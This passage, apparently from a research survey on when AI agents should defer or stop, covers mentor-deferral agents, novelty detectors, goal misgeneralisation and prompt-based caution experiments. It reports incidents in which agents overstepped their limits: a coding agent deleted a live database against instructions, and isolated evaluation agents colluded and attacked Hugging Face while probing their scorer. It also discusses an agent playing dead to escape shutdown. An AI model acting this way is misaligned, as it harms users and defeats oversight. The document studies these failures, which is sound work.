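where C is a constant that does not depend on the event or the history. If the agent has a better action it takes that one. If it has none, its best prediction is also −1 or lower, and a mentor takes over. Either way, the part of the agent that seeks reward never causes E before a mentor has.

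Ebtekar and Cohen assume that a program can decide from the agent's history and chosen action whether the event E has occurred. The proof does not depend on whether E is harmful. It protects against a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause it themselves.

One precedent may not be enough for the agent to cause E itself. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the same reasoning leaves the first few dozen occurrences of E to the mentors. This seems sensible for an action such as moving money abroad, because a single example is a poor reason to consider it routine.

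### The price of a larger L

Every extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that covers it. It also doubles a bound on how often the agent defers for safety. Over an infinite lifetime,

expected number of steps with a predicted value of −1 or lower ≤ (L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w)

To reach −1, the agent must assign negative rewards in the near future an average probability of at least 1/L. No negative reward arrives, so each of these forecasts makes the agent's predictions slightly worse than those of the true world model. The total shortfall can't exceed ln(1/w), so the agent must eventually stop making these false forecasts. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a forecast of disaster a hundred steps ahead takes a hundred steps to refute, and the agent can repeat it in the meantime.

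With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is about 6.9 million steps, or 80 days at one action per second. The table keeps γ and w the same and shows what it takes to cover more complex events:

| K(E) + C, in bits | Smallest L | Bound on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 7.3 billion |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 7.4 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8.8 × 10³³ |

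An L of 1,000 covers slightly less than 10 bits, and C uses up some of those. A program that recognises a real catastrophe in an agent's records would surely need more than 100 bits. With a program that long, the bound no longer guarantees that the agent will ever work alone in practice. Complexity in the world raises the bound much less than complexity in the catastrophe. If the true world takes 10,000 bits to describe instead of 100, the bound rises a hundredfold, but seven extra bits to describe the event raise it even more.

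These are upper limits, and the agent might defer far less often. Stopping complexity alone can force at most 500 of the 6.9 million deferrals, because the chances that a random program halts at each moment of a single history add up to less than 1, and each forced deferral accounts for at least 2/1,001 of that total. The rest of the bound allows for any other reasons the agent may have to defer. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether some value of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

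Cohen and Hutter's β has the same problem in another form. If each extra bit halves the twin world's weight, it also halves the share of belief that the agent can safely ignore.

### What the designer still has to supply

Neither agent exists as a practical program. No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, because it considers every environment that a program could generate. Restricting it to events that a program can recognise quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, would make it computable but still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of reasoning well enough for engineers to adapt them. For his earlier design, Cohen suggested training an adversary that takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the plan look bad. He also warned that such shortcuts might ruin the safety results.

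Both agents also treat all unprecedented events alike. The first cure for a disease is as new as the first accidental release of a pathogen, and the twin world that punishes the cure is just as consistent with the evidence. If none of the mentors can achieve something, a Golden Handcuffs agent whose L is large enough to cover it can't either. Bolder mentors would let the agent do more, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

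Safe mentors are harder to find than they may seem, because each one has to start from the situation that the agent and the other mentors have left. A database administrator who would never otherwise corrupt the payroll records may do so after taking over an unfamiliar migration halfway through. The proof shows that the agent won't cause the first disaster of a given kind, but not that a mentor can prevent one from the position the agent has reached.

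Ebtekar and Cohen expect their override to be sturdier than a shutdown button. Designers could program an agent to plan as if its button did nothing, so that it would have no reason to protect or disable it. But if the agent learned that its operator would scrap it after pressing the button, it might play dead, then look for ways to remove this weakness. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it will never have to yield. But the agent's own predictions trigger its override, and the mentor who takes over can redirect it or shut it down. Ebtekar and Cohen offer this as a reason for optimism, but they have not proved it.

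The agent might also build a successor without these restraints, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may have no power over the successor. The safety result covers this event if the mentors have never caused it and L is large enough. But agents routinely launch other programs, so the event must be defined more narrowly than launching a program. Recognising which new program is an unrestrained successor could take many bits, and each bit doubles the L required.

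## Whether novelty signals danger for a capable system

A Golden Handcuffs agent holds back from harmless new actions as readily as from disastrous ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff if most disasters come from actions the agent hasn't tried before, but not if most come from ordinary actions taken in the wrong place. A designer can judge novelty as a warning sign the way doctors judge a blood test, by comparing how often it appears in harmful actions and in harmless ones.

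### Novelty as a diagnostic test

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. A novelty detector flags 5 per cent of the safe actions and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. It raises about 506 flags, only 6 of which are correct, and misses the other 4 dangerous actions. If the dangerous actions are mostly ones the agent has done many times, the detector might flag only 10 per cent of them. It would then raise almost as many flags but miss 9 of the 10 dangerous actions.

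Suppose a person needs one minute to check a flagged action and always judges it correctly, and each dangerous action takes 600 minutes to fix.

| | 60% of dangers flagged | 10% of dangers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 506 | 501 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Dangers missed | 4 | 9 |
| Minutes spent checking | 506 | 501 |
| Minutes of repair avoided | 3,600 | 600 |
| Minutes of repair still needed | 2,400 | 5,400 |

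As with the smoke detector, the false alarms are worth the time they take. The first detector saves seven times as much time as it takes, and even the second saves about as much as it takes. Although false alarms are more visible than missed dangers, removing every false alarm from the second detector would save 500 minutes, while catching the nine dangers it missed would save 5,400.

What makes a flag informative is the ratio between the two flagging rates:

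odds of danger after a flag = odds before × (share of dangerous actions flagged ÷ share of safe actions flagged)

The ratio is 12 for the first detector and 2 for the second. At 1, asking about unfamiliar actions is no better than asking at random, and below 1 an unfamiliar action is safer than a familiar one. Lowering the detector's threshold helps only if the missed dangers are at least slightly unusual. If they look just like safe actions, the agent has to check half of all actions to catch half of them.

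Whether novelty is a good trigger therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous actions look new to the agent.

### The case that failures come from change

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* makes the most direct argument for a link between novelty and danger. Developers presumably saw nothing terrible during training, or they wouldn't have released the system. If it then does something terrible in use, the likely cause is distribution shift. Networks that learned to spot pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify somebody crossing away from a crosswalk.

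Plaut doesn't think more training can remove the problem, because training data can leave a question open. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on clear worktops and now finds a vase in the way, its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. Constant supervision isn't practical either, so Plaut wants agents to detect distribution shift or uncertainty themselves and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

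The argument addresses where failures come from, which is what a diagnostic test needs. But it defines distribution shift broadly, including the change from working under supervision to working without it. That change may greatly affect how an agent behaves without altering a file it is about to delete, so a detector that examines the file would miss it.

Plaut also lists exceptions. Some faults were already present in training, but developers accepted them or missed them because they were rare. Several agents can also cause harm together even though each behaves safely alone. Rare faults seem to be a large exception. A fault that appears in one action in a thousand, like the dangers in the example above, has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a thousand test actions. It can then appear in use without any change in the situation.

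Experiments on agents that type commands into a computer terminal support the link. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that a strong model had solved. They used language models to identify an unstated assumption behind each solution, then changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held. For example, if a solution saved its results in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. They left the instructions and grading unchanged and kept only tasks that a model could still solve.

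Seven models attempted each task five times. Their average success rates were:

| Task set | Task pairs | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the original tasks, but its score still fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent on the first set. Performance in the original environment poorly predicted the size of the drop. On the same set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5 to 61.9 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started lower, fell only from 89.4 to 74.2.

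Telling the agents about the change beforehand recovered about 72 per cent of the loss on average. But the agents that failed had often noticed the change on their own. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. A well-timed trigger is therefore of little use if the agent doesn't know how to respond.

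These results show that a change can make a capable agent fail, but not how often an arbitrary change does. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the old solution. They also measured whether agents finished the task, not whether they caused harm. An agent that found the read-only folder, stopped and asked somebody would have failed the task, just like one that damaged the machine.

In their own example of a good recovery, the agent could restore write access to a read-only folder and then finish the job. This is competent work if the folder became read-only by accident, but it overrides a safeguard if an administrator locked the folder on purpose. The locked folder is equally new to the agent in both cases, so its novelty doesn't indicate whether restoring access is dangerous.

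A designer might get a better signal by looking only for novelty that is likely to impair the agent's performance. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind for robots that learn by imitation. The monitor checks for consecutive unfamiliar observations and for high uncertainty about the next action. To recognise unfamiliar observations, it trains a network to copy the output of a second, random network on familiar ones, and treats a poor copy as a sign of novelty. The comparison uses the robot's internal representation of its observations, so changes that make no difference to the robot should raise fewer alarms. However, the monitor may miss an important change if the representation leaves it out.

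### A coin in the wrong place

This seems to happen in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, past enemies and gaps, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level. In this example of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the agents had learned to reach the end, which during training had always meant reaching the coin.

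*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether such an agent could recognise the change and ask for help. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with the coin in random places, and the mentor chose its next move whenever it asked for help. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and anything else earned 0. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 different levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

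With five methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure of its next move, for instance when even its most likely move had a low probability. Two others used Deep SVDD, an established anomaly detector, on either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. All seven did better than never asking, but the two anomaly detectors only roughly matched asking at random moments, and the five uncertainty-based methods did significantly worse than random asking.

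The unsure agents rarely asked for help when they met the coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after they had run past it. In the terms used earlier, they responded to surprise (the level should have ended here) rather than novelty (the coin has never been there before), so they asked too late to prevent the mistake.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do. Both did far better than the other methods. One received the screen image and learned to ask 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation and asked less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers suspect that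 the first agent's representation didn't include the coin. During training, that agent could succeed just by running to the right, so it had no need to represent the coin.

Plaut reports newer results, from work with Czempin and others, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. Two simple rules did best: having the agent ask when its most likely move has a low probability, and having it ask with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over to the mentor.

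Asking at random on every step beats deciding at random at the start because the chances accumulate. If the agent asks with probability 0.5 per cent on each step, the chance that it has asked is 22 per cent by step 50 and 78 per cent by step 300. The rule therefore works as a timer: an agent that finds the coin quickly probably never asks, while one that is stuck at the wall probably does. As Plaut points out, this succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall had killed the character, most of the requests would have come too late.

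In the earlier study, the first of these two rules did worse than asking at random. It may have improved because the mentor now keeps control and can go back for the coin even after a late request. Either way, the result is hard to attribute to novelty detection, because the rule depends only on how sure the agent is of its next move.

CoinRun also shows that situations can be equally new but differ in how dangerous they are. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. They had never seen a coin in the middle of a level either, but training had taught them to pursue the coin rather than the wall, so a coin in a new place was no longer a problem.

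The game is small and its agents are primitive next to a language model, but it is still a clear example of what Plaut worries about. The moved coin is a distribution shift, so the result is consistent with his view that such shifts cause failures. It also shows that established detectors can't be relied on to detect them.

### What detectors detect

A novelty detector may fail to warn of mistakes because it measures novelty poorly or because novelty is a poor sign of error. Research on image classifiers distinguishes between these two causes.

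Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should flag the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. One of their classifiers labelled 93.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and still labelled 80.4 per cent correctly after they doubled the brightness.

Suppose the classifier is given 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 brightened ones, along with a detector that always recognises the brightened ones as new. The detector flags all 10,000 brightened pictures, but the classifier gets 8,040 of those right, so about four in five alarms are false. The detector also misses the classifier's 630 mistakes on ordinary pictures, so it catches 76 per cent of all errors.

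Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures and tested it on 27 sets of them with two types of network. When the pictures showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, every alarm was correct because the network couldn't give the right answer. But in most of those tests the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network made those errors on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of ordinary ones. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at spotting unfamiliar pictures than at spotting errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts their distinction between detecting novelty and detecting errors, and calls novelty detection a rough proxy for errors at best.

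*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular detectors don't measure novelty. These detectors rely on a classifier trained only on the familiar categories. They check whether its internal features look unusual or whether its choice of label is uncertain, but neither check directly tests whether an image comes from a different source than the training images. In one demonstration, a network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A standard method using this network scored 0.537 at detecting dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

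The researchers set the uncertainty-based methods to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. Across 14 larger image models, the methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A detector with those rates would catch fewer than four of the ten dangers in the opening example, even if all ten were unfamiliar to the agent.

Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies and found that larger models did better, but that performance improved slowly with size. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of strange pictures helped it detect some other strange pictures, but made it over 10 per cent less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Measuring epistemic uncertainty worked less well as training data grew, because a network with plenty of data becomes confident about everything, including things it has never seen. This is a problem for designs that rely on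 disagreement between models, since the best-trained systems would give the weakest warning of novelty.

An uncertainty score can be a bad measure of novelty and still help detect errors. These researchers object that the scores are high for ordinary pictures that show several objects at once, even though such pictures are not novel. But a classifier may well mislabel such a picture, so the high score would be a useful warning for someone who wants to catch mistakes.

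An agent's errors are also harder to define than a classifier's, which are just wrong labels. An agent can carry out each step competently and still do serious damage, because an action's danger often depends on its setting.

### Ordinary acts in the wrong place

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the data in his live database. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

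Neither man's account shows how familiar the situation was to the underlying model, but commands that empty or rebuild a database are routine in software development, and developers often run them on test copies. This command was dangerous because the database was live and its owner had forbidden changes. A detector that compared the command with the model's training data would probably have found nothing unusual. One that also considered the instruction to make no changes might have done better, but it would then be checking for permission rather than novelty.

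When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no results. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. If this explanation is roughly right, something unexpected happened and the agent responded by acting when a person would ideally have stopped.

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI a year later. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributed an attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to a swarm of OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of their cyber skills. An independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, which tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about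 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

This was a cyber evaluation, so the agents' task of looking for weaknesses in computer systems was broadly familiar. The danger came from the target, a real company outside the test. We can't tell from the type of evaluation how closely the individual steps resembled anything in the agents' training, or whether the agents had ever worked together in such numbers. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can do harm while doing a familiar kind of work, but we can't infer much from it about what a novelty detector would have flagged.

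Two incidents are too few to estimate the flagging rate that the diagnostic test needs. Someone would have to collect many dangerous actions by capable agents, score each one for novelty without looking at the outcome, and do the same for a sample of safe actions. Until then, the 60 and 10 per cent in the opening example are only guesses at that rate.

### How capability changes the signal

A novelty detector may catch a smaller share of an agent's dangerous actions as the agent improves. Suppose an early agent takes 100 dangerous actions, 90 because the situation is unfamiliar and 10 because it misuses something it knows well. Broader training removes 85 of the 90 and none of the 10, leaving 15. A perfect novelty detector would have caught 90 per cent of the dangerous actions before this training, but would catch only a third afterwards, because the training removed most of the mistakes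 that novelty predicted.

Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on tasks with changed environments. It then succeeded on 29.5 per cent of new tasks of that kind, compared with 11.1 per cent after ordinary training. Having the model label each action during training, for example as an inspection, a diagnosis or a revision, raised this to 37.9 per cent. The training rewarded finishing the task, so it taught the model to carry on when something unexpected got in the way. That is useful when a program has moved to a different folder, but less useful when the obstacle is a safeguard. Developers who train for adaptability may weaken the hesitation that human-style caution depends on, although the study didn't test this.

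It is also hard to say what is new to a large model. Plaut notes that most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure distribution shift directly and often use uncertainty as a stand-in. Language models learn first from a vast body of text and then from a narrower set of tasks, so a situation can be absent from the tasks but familiar from the text. For example, a model may never have managed a hospital's network but have read thousands of pages by people who have.

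People and agents can disagree about what is unfamiliar. A supervisor may find a rare programming language exotic when the agent handles it easily. The mismatch is more worrying when the agent has practised a task extensively in simulation but no person has watched an AI system do it in the real world. The agent has no reason to pause, and its supervisors lack the experience to judge whether it should have.

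Capable agents also create new situations by acting. An image classifier doesn't choose its next picture, but an agent that writes a program, starts another agent or rearranges a file system then has to work with the results. The message board in the Hugging Face incident came from the agents' own activity. A novelty detector may give useful warnings in such cases, because nobody could have included the exact situation in training. But an agent doing creative work will continually produce new situations, nearly all of them harmless, so the detector will flag more safe actions. If the flagging rate for safe actions rises from 5 to 30 per cent while the rate for dangerous actions stays at 60, the ratio of the dangerous rate to the safe rate drops from 12 to 2.

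Greater capability can thus make novelty a weaker signal of danger, because more dangers look familiar and more harmless work looks new. It is not yet known how strong either effect is in current agents. The terminal-agent results show that strong models still fail after many ordinary changes, so they still encounter situations that are new to them.

### Asking about stakes instead

A trigger for caution can depend on what an action could destroy, regardless of how familiar the action is. A simple version requires approval before an agent deletes anything that has no backup, moves money or changes a live system. This rule would apply to Lemkin's database no matter how many times the agent had run the command.

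Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 actions in the opening example can't be undone, and that 9 of the 10 dangerous ones are among them. Checking all 200 takes 200 minutes, avoids 5,400 minutes of repair and misses one danger. This beats even the better novelty detector, but only because so few of the actions are irreversible. An agent that handles correspondence might send 3,000 emails, none of which it can take back. If each one needs a check, somebody has to approve more than 300 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

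Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. Nobody can take back a badly worded email or a leaked medical record, but only the leak is irreparable, since a follow-up message usually makes up for the email. Limiting the trigger to irreparable errors would remove most of the false alarms, but the agent would then have to judge consequences instead of checking a list of commands, and it can misjudge them. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data, and he later found that he could. That mistake was on the safe side, but an agent that wrongly believes a backup exists could delete the only copy.

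The closest thing to a test of this trigger is an experiment by Bonagiri, Plaut and others, which Plaut summarises. Twelve language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A prompt that only told the agents they could quit raised their safety rating by 0.17 on average. A prompt that required them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely raised it by 0.40, and lowered their helpfulness rating by only 0.03.

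The stricter prompt covers possible harm and missing knowledge but doesn't mention novelty. Plaut acknowledges that any reminder to be safe might have had the same effect, and that the team used only one set of tasks. The experiment also can't separate the effect of mentioning harm from the effect of mentioning missing knowledge. No trigger for caution helps if an agent recognises a risk and acts anyway.

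Like any explicit rule, a rule that triggers caution when the stakes are high depends on estimates that are least reliable in new situations. A harmless-looking script may contain a deletion, and a series of reversible steps may together cause irreparable damage. In both cases the agent underestimates the stakes, and a sense of unfamiliarity may be the only sign of the mistake.

Novelty can therefore be useful as evidence inside an explicit rule even where it makes a poor trigger by itself. With the checks at one minute each, the rule is to ask whenever the probability of danger times the minutes of repair exceeds 1. The flag changes the probability, which changes how large a possible loss has to be before the agent should ask:

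| | 60% of dangers flagged | 10% of dangers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a flagged action if the loss exceeds | 84 minutes | 501 minutes |
| Ask about an unflagged action if the loss exceeds | 2,374 minutes | 1,056 minutes |

With the better detector, the agent should ask about an action flagged as unfamiliar if it could lose someone an hour and a half, but can go ahead with an unflagged one unless it could lose them about 40 hours. With the worse detector, the two thresholds are only a factor of two apart, so in most cases the agent can decide from the size of the possible loss alone. With either detector, an agent about to wipe a live database that took months to build should ask first, however many databases it has wiped before.

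## How language-model agents act when they are unsure

A language model that labels a command dangerous when asked about it may still run that command when working as an agent. Today's agents have no separate fear memory and no explicit list of possible worlds, so their caution has to come from something else.

Engineers add caution to agents in four main ways. A developer can train the model on written principles or on examples of how people decided. A business that builds a product on the model can put instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task. The software around the model can also hold back certain commands until a person approves them. This permission check works even if the model detects no problem, but it covers only the commands that somebody thought to list, and it interrupts a person each time.

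An agent may miss a risk, notice it but act anyway, or stop when it should have acted. A measure that prevents one of these failures can leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so which measure helps depends on how the agent fails.

### What the developers write down

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

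Anthropic generally prefers judgement to clear rules, reasoning that people trust experienced professionals to work without rigid checklists. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to manipulate, but they can't anticipate every situation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models have to apply broad principles to exercise good judgement in "a wide range of novel situations". On this view, novelty is a reason to rely on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule, although good judgement may still mean stopping. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent lets somebody else decide when a situation is novel.

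Anthropic keeps some fixed rules for Claude. It thinks they make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when Claude's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate it. The strictest rules, which Anthropic calls "hard constraints", include never giving significant help with a biological weapons attack. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This goes further than the off-switch game, where the robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more certain.

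Anthropic rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach to helpfulness. It worries that training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves in general. A model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. An agent that must ask before every deletion might learn the same. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, so it doesn't prove that such rules backfire, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them.

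In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) is more specific about when an agent should ask. The assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", limit side effects, and express uncertainty. In a post about the document, OpenAI says agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the real world.

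Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a disk. Almost any reading of the request covers deleting old installers, but deleting photographs is fine only if the user meant to include them. Under OpenAI's wording, the agent should ask about the photographs. This is an informal version of the value of information, by which a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the action.

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine judgement with rules. Anthropic's approach uses judgement modelled on a good professional's, with fixed rules for extreme cases. OpenAI's is closer to an explicit rule, but it gives no numbers and leaves the model to interpret "as appropriate". Neither relies on the automatic slowing that unfamiliar or surprising events produce in people. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, so the wording is evidence of what the company intends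 rather than of what its agents do.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested how much of a model's knowledge about risk affects its actions. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. They ran several agents on these tasks, kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, and turned each into three tests.

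In one test, the model read a short description of what an agent did and had to say whether it was risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk wanted more space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. In another, the model answered the same question after seeing the full record of instructions, actions and results. In the last, the model saw the record up to just before the risky action and then continued as the agent.

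The tests covered nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. Each identified the risk in over 98 per cent of the short descriptions. With the full records, they identified it in 60 to 88 per cent of cases, with an average of 78 per cent. When they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5 to 26 per cent of cases, with an average of 13 per cent.

The drop from 98 to 78 per cent is a fair measure of how often the model fails to notice that nobody checked the files. The short description singles out this important fact, but in the full record the model has to find it.

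The drop from 78 to 13 per cent is hard to interpret because the tests weren't equally strict. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100 per cent on both sets of questions, whereas passing the last test required the highest of four safety ratings. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, so 13 per cent isn't an estimate of how often agents behave safely in ordinary work. And a model may fail to identify a risk during a task even if it would identify the same risk when asked. That is a different problem from identifying the risk and disregarding it, and a reminder should be enough to fix it.

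Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average pass rate across eight models from 14 to 45 per cent. Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a second copy of the same model that criticised each proposed action before the agent could take it. The verifier worked from a short description like the ones in the first test. With it, the average rose to 69 per cent, with no new knowledge added to the underlying model.

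DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed only 16 per cent of the time without a reminder but 69 per cent with one. Its extra reasoning apparently focused on the task until the prompt directed it to the risks. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models. A verifier that rejected every action could also score well on this test, so the pass rates don't show how much useful work a verifier would block.

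### An instruction to quit

The experiment on quitting that Plaut summarised used the same tasks, and its averages conceal large differences between models. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, report these results for the stricter prompt, with both ratings out of 3:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
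|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, mostly because they rarely quit. Averaging the two groups therefore understates how much helpfulness was lost by the models that did quit.

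Claude 4 Sonnet could quit almost three-quarters of its tasks and remain about as helpful as before, partly because its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with and couldn't fall much further. The tasks also favour quitting. Each one gives the agent a harmless but vague instruction, with a simulator set up to make the agent fail. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery but doesn't give enough detail to be sure who she is, so the agent is right to quit and ask for clarification. The experiment doesn't include ordinary tasks with no hidden danger, so it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent stop unnecessarily.

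Merely offering the option to quit had much less effect. GPT-5 quit about 1 per cent of tasks when it was free to do so, and its safety rating didn't improve. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" that only a firm instruction overcame. This fits the evidence that agents can often recognise a risk if something makes them look for it.

GPT-5's results also suggest that the prompt changed more than how often it quit. If its whole gain of 0.33 came from the 12 per cent of tasks it quit, scores on those tasks must have risen by an average of about 2.7 points on a 3-point scale. Either GPT-5 chose almost perfectly which tasks to quit, or the prompt also made it more careful on the tasks it finished. The results also call for caution because a single model, Qwen3-32B, rated every run, including its own.

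### Putting a price on asking

A prompt that demands caution doesn't tell the agent what caution costs. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small controller that takes the cost into account. At each decision, it tells the agent to ask the user, look something up, make a change that can be undone, or make one that can't. It chooses the option with the highest predicted score:

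score = success − λ × cost of the interaction − η × critical error

The success and critical error terms are the predicted chances of those outcomes. A critical error is an irreversible action that goes through without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η are both set to 1, so a critical error counts as much as failing the task.

Records of past runs don't show what would have happened if the agent had asked, so the researchers saved simulated tasks at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each permitted option for one turn, and then let it continue as usual. This gave them 3,115 outcomes to train the controller on.

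The controller raised a Qwen3-8B agent's task score, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.034 on new examples from the original pool of tasks and by 0.022 on new kinds of task. These gains may not hold for other kinds of task, because both confidence intervals include zero after accounting for differences between kinds. The rate of critical errors also rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the three comparisons with detailed figures, so Liu and colleagues call this a result about competence, not safety.

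The controller also failed to learn when to ask the user, choosing to ask in only 0.36 per cent of decisions. The team built 24 pairs of tasks in which the agent could look up a missing fact in one version, but only the user knew it in the other. In all 24 pairs, the controller preferred looking the fact up in both versions.

Doubling the penalty for critical errors made no detectable difference to the value of the controller's choices. This may be because the training data gave the controller no reason to learn that asking was safer. The agent went on to make a critical error in 4.3 per cent of cases when it was forced to ask a question, compared with 3.7 per cent when it was forced to take an irreversible action. The comparison is rough, because an irreversible action was available at only about a fifth of the decision points. Still, one question gave little visible protection once the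 agent went back to its usual behaviour, and in CoinRun too the effect of asking for help depended on what happened afterwards.

The labels were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the process, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A sensible explicit rule can still lead to bad choices if its estimates are this noisy.

The experiment provides some evidence about needless stopping. The team adapted two published rules that intervened at every decision, mostly by making the agent ask. Agents using these rules scored 0.15 and 0.14 lower than agents using the controller. When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it also lowered the score, to 0.071 below that of the unaided agent. The researchers got their gains only by handing control back to the agent once the controller had proposed the same option three times in a row. The rules that lowered the task score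 also led to fewer critical errors, so some of the lost work was in exchange for greater safety.

### Agents and people facing the same risk

None of these experiments compares an agent's attitude to risk with a person's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players chose one of nine positions. Positions further out gave larger rewards but carried a higher chance of capture by a predator, which players had to learn from experience. They played 120 rounds alone and 60 in pairs, with the pair's position set halfway between the two choices.

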